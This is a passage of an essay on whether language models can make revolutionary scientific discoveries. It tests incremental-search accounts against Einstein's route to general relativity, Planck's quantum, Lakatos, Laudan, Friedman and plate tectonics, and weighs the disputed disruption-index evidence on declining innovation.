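In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind uses the same history to argue that no error-driven search could have found general relativity, and that large language models cannot make discoveries of this kind. Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, an intuitive "jump" leads from sense experience to a system of axioms, and logic then leads from the axioms to testable consequences.

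Zahavy asks which kind of inference could lead from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Induction finds patterns in data, and many AI researchers think of discovery as finding the shortest program that reproduces the data. But Newton's theory already reproduced the data almost perfectly, so a system built to reduce its errors would have had hardly any to reduce. Adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, to account for the remaining error would also have been a smaller change than curving space. Deduction doesn't help either, because it works out what follows from axioms and cannot supply them. That leaves abduction, which proposes explanations.

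The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy thinks language models can do ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the disease that best fits some symptoms. He thinks they can't do what the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls "manipulative" abduction, in which the thinker acts on an imagined situation and observes what happens. Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see objects drop to the floor exactly as they do on earth. Zahavy thinks Einstein could do this because he knew what falling and being pushed feel like, and that a system trained on text has no substitute for those feelings. He proposes giving AI systems a simulated world they can act in. *Einstein World Models* (2026) similarly proposes a language model that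 generates short videos as thought experiments while it reasons.

Whether Newton's theory produced a large error signal depends on how one measures error. The unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit is a tiny share of all the motion in the solar system, but a likelihood measures error against the precision of the observations. If the observed figure is uncertain by 2 arcseconds, Newton's theory with only the known planets misses by more than 21 times the uncertainty. Assuming normally distributed errors, the result is about $10^{100}$ times less probable than it would be under a theory that predicts 43. A Bayesian model would therefore have had strong reason to change something. Its difficulty, like that of the astronomers, would have been that adding a single unseen planet removes the error without changing Newton's laws.

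Einstein knew about the error in Mercury's predicted orbit from the beginning of his work on gravitation, though he is often said to have had no interest in anomalies. On Christmas Eve 1907, he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he was working on gravitation and hoped to explain Mercury's perihelion. *Testing gravity with the two-body problem* (2020), for example, presents Mercury only as a later confirmation of general relativity, but it is right that his main motive was to bring gravity and special relativity together. He could not have worked out from the error how to correct it.

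### Einstein's route from 1907 to 1915

Zahavy's account of the history follows the historian and philosopher of physics John Norton. In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein went through physics branch by branch to see what needed to change. Electrodynamics needed no change, and mechanics needed some adjustment. He then wanted to extend the principle of relativity from steady motion to acceleration, which led him to the thought about the falling man. That thought led to the equivalence principle, which holds that within a small region the effects of gravity are the same as those of acceleration.

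The equivalence principle has consequences that nobody could have inferred from the data. Light crosses a box 3 metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. If the box accelerates upward as fast as objects fall on earth, the light lands about $5\times10^{-16}$ metres lower than it started, less than the width of a proton. The principle implies that gravity must bend light in the same way. By 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which light bends, clocks slow down, and the speed of light varies from place to place.

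Einstein then realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. By this stage he had several requirements for the theory. It should cover accelerated observers and satisfy the equivalence principle. Freely falling bodies should follow the straightest available paths. Every kind of energy, including gravity's own, should be a source of gravity. Where gravity is weak and motion is slow, the equations should reduce to Newton's.

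In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann found almost the right equations but rejected them because they thought the equations failed to reduce to Newton's for weak, unchanging fields. They had wrongly assumed what such a field must look like. Instead they published ten complicated equations with no clear geometrical meaning, in a paper known as the *Entwurf* ("outline"). Einstein and Michele Besso calculated what the new theory implied for Mercury and got 18 arcseconds per century. Einstein kept the theory anyway and defended it for two years.

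In 1915 the defence collapsed. The theory had the wrong figure for Mercury, it could not handle rotation, and Einstein's proof that its equations were the only possible ones turned out to be faulty. He went back to equations that hold in every system of coordinates and sent the Prussian Academy a paper in each of four successive weeks that November. The last change was a small one:

$$R_{ik} = -\kappa T_{ik} \quad\longrightarrow\quad R_{ik} = -\kappa\left(T_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}g_{ik}T\right).$$

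Here $R_{ik}$ describes the curvature of spacetime, $T_{ik}$ the matter and energy in it, $g_{ik}$ how distances and times are measured, $T$ is a sum formed from $T_{ik}$, and $\kappa$ is a constant. In empty space the matter terms are zero and both versions reduce to the same equation, so Einstein could announce the correct 43 arcseconds for Mercury on 18 November, a week before he had the final equations.

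Much of this looks like local search. From 1913, Einstein tested equations against a fixed list of requirements. He got stuck on a theory that seemed better than similar ones because he had misjudged the best alternative, and he eventually gave it up because of bad results. Zahavy agrees that this period was a search, and suggests that present-day AI could have carried it out, and even found the mistake, if someone had supplied Einstein's assumptions. The disagreement is about 1907 and the years just after, before the list existed.

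Even there, less depended on bodily feeling than Zahavy suggests. Einstein had never been in a falling box. He relied on the textbook fact that all bodies fall equally fast, which the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Einstein's new step was to treat this as a statement about all of physics, including light and clocks. The thought experiment may well have led him to that step, but this doesn't show that it was the only way to get there.

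### Routes without a falling man

The researcher Yong Zheng-Xin made this reply in August 2026, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises it. The physicist Richard Feynman later showed how to derive Einstein's equations without starting from curved space or the equivalence principle. He began with special relativity and quantum theory, in which particles carry forces, and asked what kind of particle could carry gravity. It must have no mass, because gravity has a long range, and its spin, another property of particles, must be 2.

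The simplest theory of such a particle gives Mercury an advance of about 57 arcseconds, a third too much. It is also inconsistent, because it leaves out the gravity produced by the field's own energy. Including that contribution changes the field's energy, which requires another correction, and so on. The complete series of corrections adds up to general relativity, which gives 43 arcseconds for Mercury.

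Feynman's derivation of Einstein's field equations from the theory of spin-2 particles is close to what an incremental model does, because it makes one correction after another, each to remove a contradiction. It answers the claim that only an embodied thinker could find the equations. It is weaker as alternative history, since physicists did not have the theory of spin-2 particles until the 1930s, and Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach.

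Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, describes a kind of discovery that seems to need no body. He calls it identity abduction, and it consists in proposing that two structures from different fields are the same object. The proposal must not already be in the prompt, must say exactly which part corresponds to which, and must have a consequence that someone can check afterwards. In Farmer's example, from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 received a figure from a theory of the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave, and was told to search the web for images that looked similar. It found that maps of how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies use the same style of drawing, and proposed that both fields rely on the same mathematical operation. The algebra matched, up to a constant factor.

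Farmer presents this as a single case that shows only what is possible. A person supplied the search strategy, and the first checks took place in the same research workflow that produced the idea. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may also be an identity of this sort. It fits the conditions fairly well, since it equates acceleration with a gravitational field and implies that light bends. But Claude was told to look for a match, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity and acceleration were worth comparing.

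*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) reports an experiment with the same limit, in which fourteen language models had to supply the missing part of incomplete tables. In the simplest problem, a hidden set lies between two sets that have one element each, and the natural answer is that it has one element too. The researchers then required the hidden set to have at most three elements and to allow a swap that moves something while the element connecting it to the other sets stays in place. The only solution is a set of three elements, one fixed and two that change places.

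Across 13,300 answers given under conditions that ruled out the natural solution, models gave that solution once. On one set of problems, three models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct but unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models do not keep giving the default answer when a stated condition rules it out. But Shi and colleagues wrote the conditions for every trial, and they say that proposing the conditions is a separate step, which they did not test.

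### Planck and the cost of error

Balani and Panda think that both sides have missed something more basic than a body. Their example is Max Planck's 1900 work on the radiation of hot objects. As they tell it, classical physics implied that a hot object gives off an infinite amount of energy at high frequencies, the "ultraviolet catastrophe". Planck could not accept an infinite answer, so he proposed that energy comes in units of $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ a new constant. No bodily experience was involved, and no data pointed to the idea. The error forced the change because it had become too serious to tolerate.

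They turn this into a condition on any system that is to invent new axioms. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of its error and $E_{\text{cost}}$ the physical cost of its operation, the cost must rise with the error:

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0.$$

A language model with fixed weights does not meet the condition, because producing a wrong word takes as much electricity as producing a right one. Balani and Panda also cite tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent on familiar results to 17 per cent on problems far from its training data. The entropy of its output, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, hardly changed.

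The history is wrong in ways that matter to the argument. Planck's problem in the autumn of 1900 was new data. Physicists had been using a law that Wilhelm Wien proposed in 1896, which gives a finite amount of energy and which Planck thought he had derived from first principles. Then Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured radiation far into the infrared and found much more of it than Wien's law allowed. Planck responded within days. Leaving out constants, he changed the energy at frequency $\nu$ and temperature $T$ as follows:

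$$\frac{\nu^3}{e^{h\nu/kT}} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\nu^3}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At a wavelength of 51 micrometres and a temperature of 1,500 °C, the extra $-1$ makes the result almost seven times larger. Planck found it by adding a term to an expression for entropy so that the formula would agree with Wien's law at high frequencies and with the new measurements at low ones. It is hard to think of a better example of a small edit in response to a large error.

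The infinite energy played little part in this. Lord Rayleigh had published a version of the classical law in June 1900, but Planck did not treat it as a crisis, and the physicist Paul Ehrenfest coined the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. It is also unclear whether Planck proposed that energy comes in units. Two months after finding his formula, he derived it by dividing energy into portions of size $h\nu$ to count the ways of sharing them out. Balani and Panda acknowledge that he at first treated this as a formal device. Kuhn went further in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), arguing that Planck still thought of an oscillator's energy as continuous, and that Einstein and Ehrenfest were the first to see, in 1905 and 1906, that the formula required a break with classical physics. Other historians think that Planck did mean the portions to be real, or that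 he left the matter open.

On Kuhn's account, the introduction of the quantum fits an incremental model better than a jump. A failed prediction led to a small change in a formula, the formula needed a derivation, the derivation used a counting trick, and others then found that the trick had to be more than a mathematical device. The infinite energy implied by Rayleigh's law became important in that last stage. By about 1908 Hendrik Lorentz had convinced many physicists that classical theory unavoidably leads to this law, so they had to choose between classical theory and Planck's formula.

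A learner needs some reason to give up a theory, but Balani and Panda don't show that the reason has to be physical. The Metropolis rule penalizes errors, because a theory that predicts badly is likely to be replaced by a neighbour, but the computer uses the same electricity either way. Gamal Eldin's tests show that those models judged their own reliability poorly, which is a different weakness. And a penalty that grows with error would have given Einstein little reason to change theories, because the existing theory's errors were so small.

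### Signals other than a failed prediction

Einstein's strongest reason to change the theory of gravity was that Newton's theory contradicted special relativity. In Newton's theory, if the sun suddenly moved, its pull on the earth would change at the same instant. Special relativity has no "same instant" that holds for everyone, so the two theories cannot both be right. A model that scores each theory on its own data would not detect the contradiction, since both do well. A model that scores them together would have to give the combination a probability of zero, however well each theory predicts.

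A contradiction is about as strong a signal as a model could have that something has to change, and a modeller can include it. Zahavy grants that an AI system could find the contradiction between special relativity and Newtonian gravity by checking the literature for inconsistencies. But the contradiction doesn't show which theory to change. Physicists could have given up special relativity, then only a few years old, and kept Newton's theory, which had two centuries of success behind it.

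Once physicists had decided to make gravity obey special relativity, Mercury became much more useful. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked out the simplest theory of this kind, in which a single number at each place describes gravity. Its prediction can be compared with the others:

| Theory | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Newton, known planets only | 0 |
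| Nordström (1913) | −7 |
| Einstein and Grossmann (1913) | 18 |
| Spin-2 particle, before corrections | 57 |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 |
| Observed | 43 |

An error too small or too easily patched to start a revolution could still help decide its outcome. But it was not a simple test of which changes to keep. Einstein knew in 1913 that his theory gave 18 arcseconds per century for the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion, where about 43 were observed, and he kept the theory until other problems appeared too.

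Unexplained coincidences may also give a learner reason to abandon a theory. Newton's theory uses mass twice, once for how strongly gravity pulls on a body and once for how hard the body is to accelerate. Nothing in the theory requires the two to match, which Wells thinks should have troubled people for centuries. Suppose a model allows the ratio of the two masses in one material to be anywhere from 0 to 2 times the ratio in another, with every value equally likely. The chance that the ratios agree to one part in a billion is then one in a billion. Data showing that agreement favor a theory that requires it over this model by a factor of a billion, even though Newton's theory fits the data perfectly.

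A Newtonian can recover most of this by declaring the two masses equal as a law of nature, which is more or less what physicists did. This adds only one line to the theory. The coincidence then favours Einstein's theory only by the penalty for that extra line, which is probably too small to offset the added complexity of curved spacetime. The coincidence is evidence for Einstein's theory, but whether it is strong enough depends on how heavily the modeller penalises a brute fact.

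Zahavy objects to simplicity as a guide because one sees it only afterwards. General relativity replaces Newton's single gravitational potential with ten quantities, and the theories on the way to it were messier still, so a search that insisted on a simpler theory at every step would have stopped at once. This problem of the worse theory in the middle is a fair objection to using simplicity alone. But each new theory satisfied more of Einstein's demands than the one before it. His 1912 theory met the demand for equivalence, which Newton's did not. The 1913 theory also covered changing fields and counted energy as a source of gravity, and the 1915 theory met the demand for all systems of coordinates as well.

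Kuhn would say that the difficulty remains, because the demands are themselves the new standard. *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2022) disputes that. It argues that Newton already required more than correct predictions, since he wanted different phenomena to give accurate and agreeing measurements of the same quantities, and that by this standard a Newtonian should have accepted Einstein's theory. Hall's law, for example, fails this standard because the exponent of 2.00000016 derived from Mercury's orbit does not match the Moon's. This is good reason to think that scientists could judge the finished theory by old standards.

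It is less help with Einstein's work of 1907. Two of his demands, agreement with special relativity and with Newton's results, come from requiring theories to be consistent, and a modeller could build that requirement in without knowing the answer. But Einstein took another demand, that accelerated observers count equally, partly from the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach's criticism of absolute space, and many capable physicists who had read Mach saw no need for it. A designer who built this demand into a model would be supplying much of what Zahavy calls the jump. To make the jump itself, the model would have to generate such demands and keep the ones that led to better theories, and a useful demand might not lead to a better theory for years.

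## Do foundations change all at once or one part at a time?

Einstein dropped some of physicists' requirements for a theory of gravity but kept others, such as agreement with Newton's results where gravity is weak. He could test new equations against the requirements he kept. A revolution that replaced theories, methods and aims together would leave scientists with no such test, and an incremental model would have no score for choosing its next small step. If the parts change at different times, the unchanged parts can serve as a test for changes to the rest.

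Kuhn wrote in 1962 that scientists learn a paradigm's theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture", so the standards usually shift when the paradigm does. Lakatos, Laudan and the philosopher Michael Friedman each tried to identify what stays the same during such a shift.

### A core and a belt

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists work in long research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation formed the hard core of one programme. The number of planets belonged to its protective belt, so astronomers could add Neptune without changing the laws.

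Lakatos thought that much of this work follows the programme's own plan rather than responding to failed predictions. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun. His third law rules that model out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both orbit their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and let the planets pull on one another. He knew each model was wrong before he compared it with observations, and roughly what the next one would be.

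A programme is progressive while its changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. It degenerates when its members only patch it after each failure. Scientists have reason to leave a degenerating programme for a progressive one.

Lakatos's account is more or less an incremental model with part of the theory held fixed. Scientists can make small edits to the belt and get credit for new predictions, but they can only replace the core as a whole. Lakatos remarked in a footnote that a hard core develops slowly, through trial and error, but said he would not discuss the process. That is unfortunate, because an incremental model would have to explain it.

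Kuhn replied that Lakatos had mostly renamed Kuhn's ideas: the hard core was the paradigm, work in the protective belt was normal science, and degeneration was crisis. He also asked how scientists could tell at the time that a programme was degenerating. Lakatos admitted that a programme might recover and that people could reasonably stay with one that was doing badly. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who doubted that science has any fixed method, answered that scientists could then do anything without violating Lakatos's standard.

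### Three levels that can change separately

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan divided what scientists share into theories, methods and aims. He argued that scientists can revise any one of these while relying on the other two.

Drug trials are one of his examples. To find out whether a drug worked, doctors compared patients who took it with patients who did not. They then learned that people often improve just because they believe they are receiving treatment, so they gave the comparison group a dummy pill. When they found that a doctor's expectations also affect the results, they stopped telling the doctors who was getting which pill. These factual discoveries changed the standard of evidence, while the aim of finding out whether a drug worked stayed the same.

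In a larger case, which took about a century, theories changed before the official rules for judging them did. Newton's followers officially disapproved of hypotheses about things nobody could observe, but by the middle of the eighteenth century many of the most successful theories of heat and electricity relied on invisible fluids. A few supporters of these theories, such as David Hartley and Georges-Louis Le Sage, argued for judging a hypothesis by whether its consequences were true. By the 1830s and 1840s, leading writers on method such as John Herschel and William Whewell accepted a version of this approach.

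Aims can change for reasons too. Scientists once aimed for certain knowledge, and most gave up that aim when they decided nobody could achieve it.

If each of the three levels has an old and a new version, there are eight combinations. A community that changes one level at a time passes through two mixed combinations on its way from all old to all new, and it can change the levels in six orders. Like Nersessian, Laudan thought that Kuhn had compared only the beginning and the end of the change.

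Foundations can change one part at a time, as Laudan proposes, only if scientists could reasonably have accepted the mixed combinations along the way, much as the search from theory A to theory C had to get through theory B. His examples show that scientists could comfortably accept some mixed combinations, but not that every revolution had one available.

Kuhn's lecture on theory choice already contained a partial answer. He allowed that accuracy, scope and fruitfulness are permanent values of science, provided one keeps the list short and vague. But he thought that scientists had changed how they apply and weigh these values, often in connection with particular changes of theory. His example arguably supports Laudan's view more than his own. Before the seventeenth century, only astronomers expected a theory to agree with numerical measurements. The expectation then spread to mechanics,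 to chemistry, heat and electricity in the decades around 1800, and to much of biology in the twentieth century. Scientists in one field can borrow such a standard from another, so they do not create it afresh in each revolution.

### Keeping the old theory as a special case

Friedman, in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), agreed with Kuhn that some parts of a theory are more than beliefs about the world, because they make other parts testable. Newton's law of gravity relates a force to an acceleration. Without calculus and the laws of motion, the law has no definite meaning and no observation can count for or against it. Einstein's equations depend in the same way on the geometry of curved spaces and the principle of equivalence. Before physicists had these, general relativity was not yet a possibility to which they could assign even a low probability, which is the Bayesian's problem of the missing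 prior.

Friedman argues that the old and new frameworks are still connected in two ways. The new one contains the old as an approximate special case, so people who adopt it can explain why the old one worked. The new principles also develop from the old ones through steps that philosophical argument makes reasonable. For example, Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré had argued for decades about whether geometry is a matter of fact or convention, and Ernst Mach about whether absolute motion makes sense, before Einstein used their ideas in a new way.

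Kuhn died before Friedman's book appeared. He had called his own late position a "post-Darwinian Kantianism", meaning that shared concepts make experience possible but can change, which is close to Friedman's view. But he would not have accepted that treating the old theory as a special case of the new one connects the two, because he thought only the equations carry over, not the concepts. Friedman largely concedes this, which is why he needs the philosophical steps as well.

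An incremental model could still require new theories to recover the old results, but this requirement fits mathematical physics best. Phlogiston theory, for example, is not a limiting case of the oxygen theory.

### From Wegener to plate tectonics

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America, fossils of the same land animals and plants on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient ice sheets in what are now warm countries. Most geologists attributed the fossils to land bridges that had since sunk. Many explained mountains as wrinkles that formed as the earth cooled and shrank.

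Wegener argued against the land bridges using a principle geologists already accepted, that continents are made of lighter rock than the layer beneath them and in effect float on it. A bridge of continental rock therefore could not simply sink. His explanation of how continents move was much weaker. He proposed that the tides and the earth's rotation pushed them through the ocean floor, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small. One geologist complained in 1922 that believing Wegener would mean forgetting everything the field had learned in 70 years. Arthur Holmes, another British geologist, soon suggested that slow currents in hot rock could carry the continents along, but nobody could test this and few took it up.

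The next evidence came from magnetism. Some rocks record the direction of the earth's magnetic field when they form. The field's angle to the horizontal, $I$, depends on the latitude $\lambda$:

$$\tan I = 2\tan\lambda.$$

A rock magnetised at 49 degrees therefore formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees, wherever it is now. In the early 1950s British researchers used rocks of different ages to trace where the magnetic pole had been, and found that it seemed to have wandered. The earth's whole outer shell might have turned relative to the poles, which would explain the wandering without continental drift because the continents would have kept their distances from one another. The geophysicist Keith Runcorn held that view until about 1956, when the path of the pole calculated from North American rocks did not match the path from European ones. The two paths roughly agreed if the Atlantic were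 closed up.

Runcorn's earlier position is the kind of intermediate theory that a stepwise path needs. It held that the continents could move, but not apart, which was reasonable given the evidence in 1954.

Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards, and sinks back at deep trenches. In Hess's account, the continents move with the sea floor instead of ploughing through it. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge combined this idea with evidence that the earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. (The Canadian Lawrence Morley had the same idea but could not get it published.) If the sea floor spreads and the field reverses, the floor should carry stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions, in mirror image on either side of a ridge.

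Few people were convinced until 1966, by which time others had dated the reversals in lava on land. If the sea floor moves away from a ridge at 4.5 centimetres a year, or 45 kilometres every million years, reversals that happened 0.7, 0.9 and 2.5 million years ago should be recorded about 32, 41 and 113 kilometres from the crest. The distance to one stripe is enough to calculate the speed, which then predicts the distances to the others. A survey across a ridge in the South Pacific found the stripes at the predicted distances and almost perfectly symmetrical, and cores of sediment from the sea bed recorded the same series of reversals. In 1967 the seismologist Lynn Sykes showed that during earthquakes the sea floor between segments of ridge slips in the direction that spreading requires, opposite to the direction that the offset of the ridges suggests. By 1968 Dan McKenzie, Jason Morgan,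 Xavier Le Pichon and others had described the earth's surface as a small number of rigid moving plates.

The old assumptions went at different times. The dates are approximate, because specialists and their colleagues rarely moved together.

| Assumption | When it lost support | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains form because the earth is cooling and shrinking | 1900s to 1930s | Radioactive rocks supply heat |
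| Continents have kept their latitudes | 1950s | Magnetism of old rocks |
| Drifting continents must push through the sea floor | Early 1960s | Hess's account of spreading |
| The ocean floor is ancient and permanent | 1960s, mainly from 1966 | Magnetic stripes |
| Continents are the units that move | 1965 to 1968 | Plates contain both continent and sea floor |

Throughout the debate over continental drift, geologists went on dating rocks, comparing fossils, treating continents as floating, and trying to explain the earth by physical processes. Their methods shifted somewhat, with measurements at sea coming to count for more and fieldwork for less. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that American geologists resisted drift partly because they thought good geology required much observation and a distrust of single grand hypotheses. So Kuhn was right that standards were part of the dispute.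 But enough of those standards stayed in place for the magnetic stripes on the sea floor to persuade people who had spent their careers opposing drift.

A crisis is hard to find beforehand. Most geologists in the 1950s were carrying on with their usual work, and the decisive data came from oceanographers surveying the sea floor, often with naval money. Kuhn allowed for such cases in his 1969 postscript, where he wrote that a crisis is only the usual prelude to a revolution, and that a new instrument or law in one specialty can cause a crisis in another. This protects his account but makes it difficult to say what sort of history would count against it.

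This case is encouraging for an incremental model. Each contributor changed one or two assumptions, and the main outside change was in the supply of data. A sceptic who had ignored the subject since the 1920s met all these changes at once in 1966 or 1967 and may well have experienced a conversion.

### Testing the claims on more cases

It is possible to find a scientific revolution that fits almost any theory of revolutions. In the 1980s Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan, Rachel Laudan and several colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They collected more than two hundred claims about scientific change from Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan and others, and rewrote them in neutral terms, using "guiding assumptions" for both paradigms and hard cores. They asked historians and philosophers to check a selection of the claims against particular episodes. *Scrutinizing Science* (1988) contains roughly fifteen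 of these studies, from Galileo to plate tectonics.

The case studies gave little support to the claim that guiding assumptions change abruptly and totally. They gave more support to Kuhn's claim that scientists will leave difficulties unsolved for years without giving up their assumptions. Lakatos's claim about new predictions did rather badly, because scientists often gave theories as much credit for explaining facts they already knew.

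The project is more systematic than anything before it, but its cases were not a random sample, and each author judged their own case. Rewriting a claim in neutral terms can also remove what made it distinctive. Laudan, one of the editors, had already argued in print that change is piecemeal.

### Who changes their mind

Kuhn approvingly quoted Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. If that were generally true, revolutions would depend little on anyone revising a theory, whether in small steps or large ones.

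In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Max Planck's claim that new theories win because their opponents die, using 67 British scientists who were already adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. By 1869, about three-quarters had accepted that species evolve. Those who had accepted it were about 40 years old on average in 1859, against about 48 for those who had not, but age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. Most of these scientists changed their minds while still working. They accepted evolution more readily than natural selection, which many of them continued to doubt.

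Deaths do matter in another way, because they can bring newcomers into a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared small fields of the life sciences that had lost one of 452 eminent, still-active researchers with similar fields whose stars lived. After a star died, the star's collaborators published about a fifth less in the field. Other people published about 8 per cent more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had held positions from which they could block papers or grants, so newcomers had stayed away, it seems, mostly because they were reluctant to compete with them.

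The comparison makes it likely that the deaths caused the change. But the fields are tiny, and a new line of work within one is rarely a new paradigm. The result is evidence about which theories a community explores, something a model of a single learner leaves out.

Rodriguez-Sickert, Cosmelli and colleagues (2015), in *The Underlying Social Dynamics of Paradigm Shifts*, built a model that includes the scientific community. Between 12 and 36 simulated researchers start on a low hill, which represents the old paradigm, and a valley separates them from a higher one. Each researcher climbs the local slope, takes random steps, and moves towards colleagues who are higher up and away from those who are lower down. When researchers ignore their colleagues, they cross the valley one by one and nothing looks like a revolution. When they give their colleagues a little weight, a few pioneers cross,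 the rest follow in a rush, and the average time for everyone to cross drops steeply. When the weight on colleagues is about 70 per cent, the crowd on the old hill holds the pioneers back and the shift takes longest.

So a community of hill-climbers can produce both long quiet periods and sudden shifts through the same mechanism. But height means the same thing on both hills, and all the researchers can measure it accurately, so the model assumes the shared standard that Kuhn thought was missing. It also doesn't allow anyone to go back.

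### Counting disruption

Citation records cover far more science than historians can study case by case. The disruption index, or CD index, uses them to estimate whether a paper displaces the work it builds on. Let $N_F$ be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

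$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

If 6 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only its references, the score is $4/20$, or 0.2. Scores run from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. They reported that it fell between 1945 and 2010. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, put the drop at around 90 per cent. If the index measured paradigm shifts, this would mean that they had almost stopped happening in science.

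The main criticism concerns papers with no recorded references. For these, $N_B$ and $N_R$ are both zero, so a single later citation gives the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents that scored exactly 1. A fault in the graphing software had left them off the original charts, though they still counted in the averages. Holst and colleagues then checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents that had no references in the databases, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did list references. Old records have more gaps of this kind, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. Without the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks for patents.

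In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics had sampled papers from a poorer database than theirs. The critics' database included editorials, obituaries and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the 48 sampled papers that were also in Park and colleagues' database, 45 had their references properly recorded there. When Park and colleagues excluded all works without references, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

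The defenders also ran the critics' statistical model and found that scores fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel prizewinner's. That is a real decline, but it is much smaller than the one in the 2023 paper, where scores in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to about zero. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the model adjusts for changes in citation habits as well as for missing references. Even so, most of the original drop seems to disappear in the defenders' own results.

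Even with complete records, longer reference lists would still lower scores. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that these lists keep growing. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The more references a paper has, the more later papers cite at least one of them, which raises $N_R$ and pushes the score towards zero. In the example above, raising $N_R$ from 12 to 32 halves the score to 0.1, even though citations to the new paper have not changed. After allowing for this, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

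Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that this period comes after the steepest part of the fall. They list 105 studies, most of which report a decline, including some that use no citations and look at cars, mobile phones or Brazilian dance music. Their co-authors include Park, Leahey and Funk. Many of the studies apply the same index to overlapping databases, so a shared fault would affect all of those studies. One study on the list found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers held steady. This looks more like growth in routine work than a shortage of breakthroughs.

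*Nature* published the critique and a reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critique had a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to VUB, the critics' university in Brussels. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved, and quoted Funk as saying that citations are "kind of far" from the ideas one wants to measure.

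Disruption scores are even less direct evidence of paradigm shifts. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, criticise a recent study that used the index to detect Kuhnian paradigm shifts. A paper can score 0.33 with only three citations, if two of the citing papers cite none of its references. In that study's own data, Iraq (57.5 per cent) and Nigeria (56 per cent) had the highest shares of disruptive papers, compared with 26.9 per cent for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index reflects local citation habits. Newig, Rose and colleagues, in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, add that a paper can score well by giving an old idea a new name, or because its field has split into groups that do not read one another's sources.

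The index can also miss an exemplar. In 1965 Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham published what became a standard way of calculating how electrons behave in molecules and solids, and thousands of researchers learned to treat new problems like theirs. Their paper scores −0.22, probably because people tend to cite it together with a 1964 paper it builds on.

Newig and colleagues report two studies of breakthroughs. One examined 761 major discoveries, most of them prizewinning, and found that virtually all had developed cumulatively. The other classed the vast majority of 335 breakthrough articles as normal science. These results suggest that important work rarely overturns a framework, but they do not show how frameworks change when they do change. Five years of citations is too short a period to show that. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists did not accept that continents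 move until more than half a century later, after a series of papers that each changed part of geologists' view.

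## What AI systems have and have not discovered

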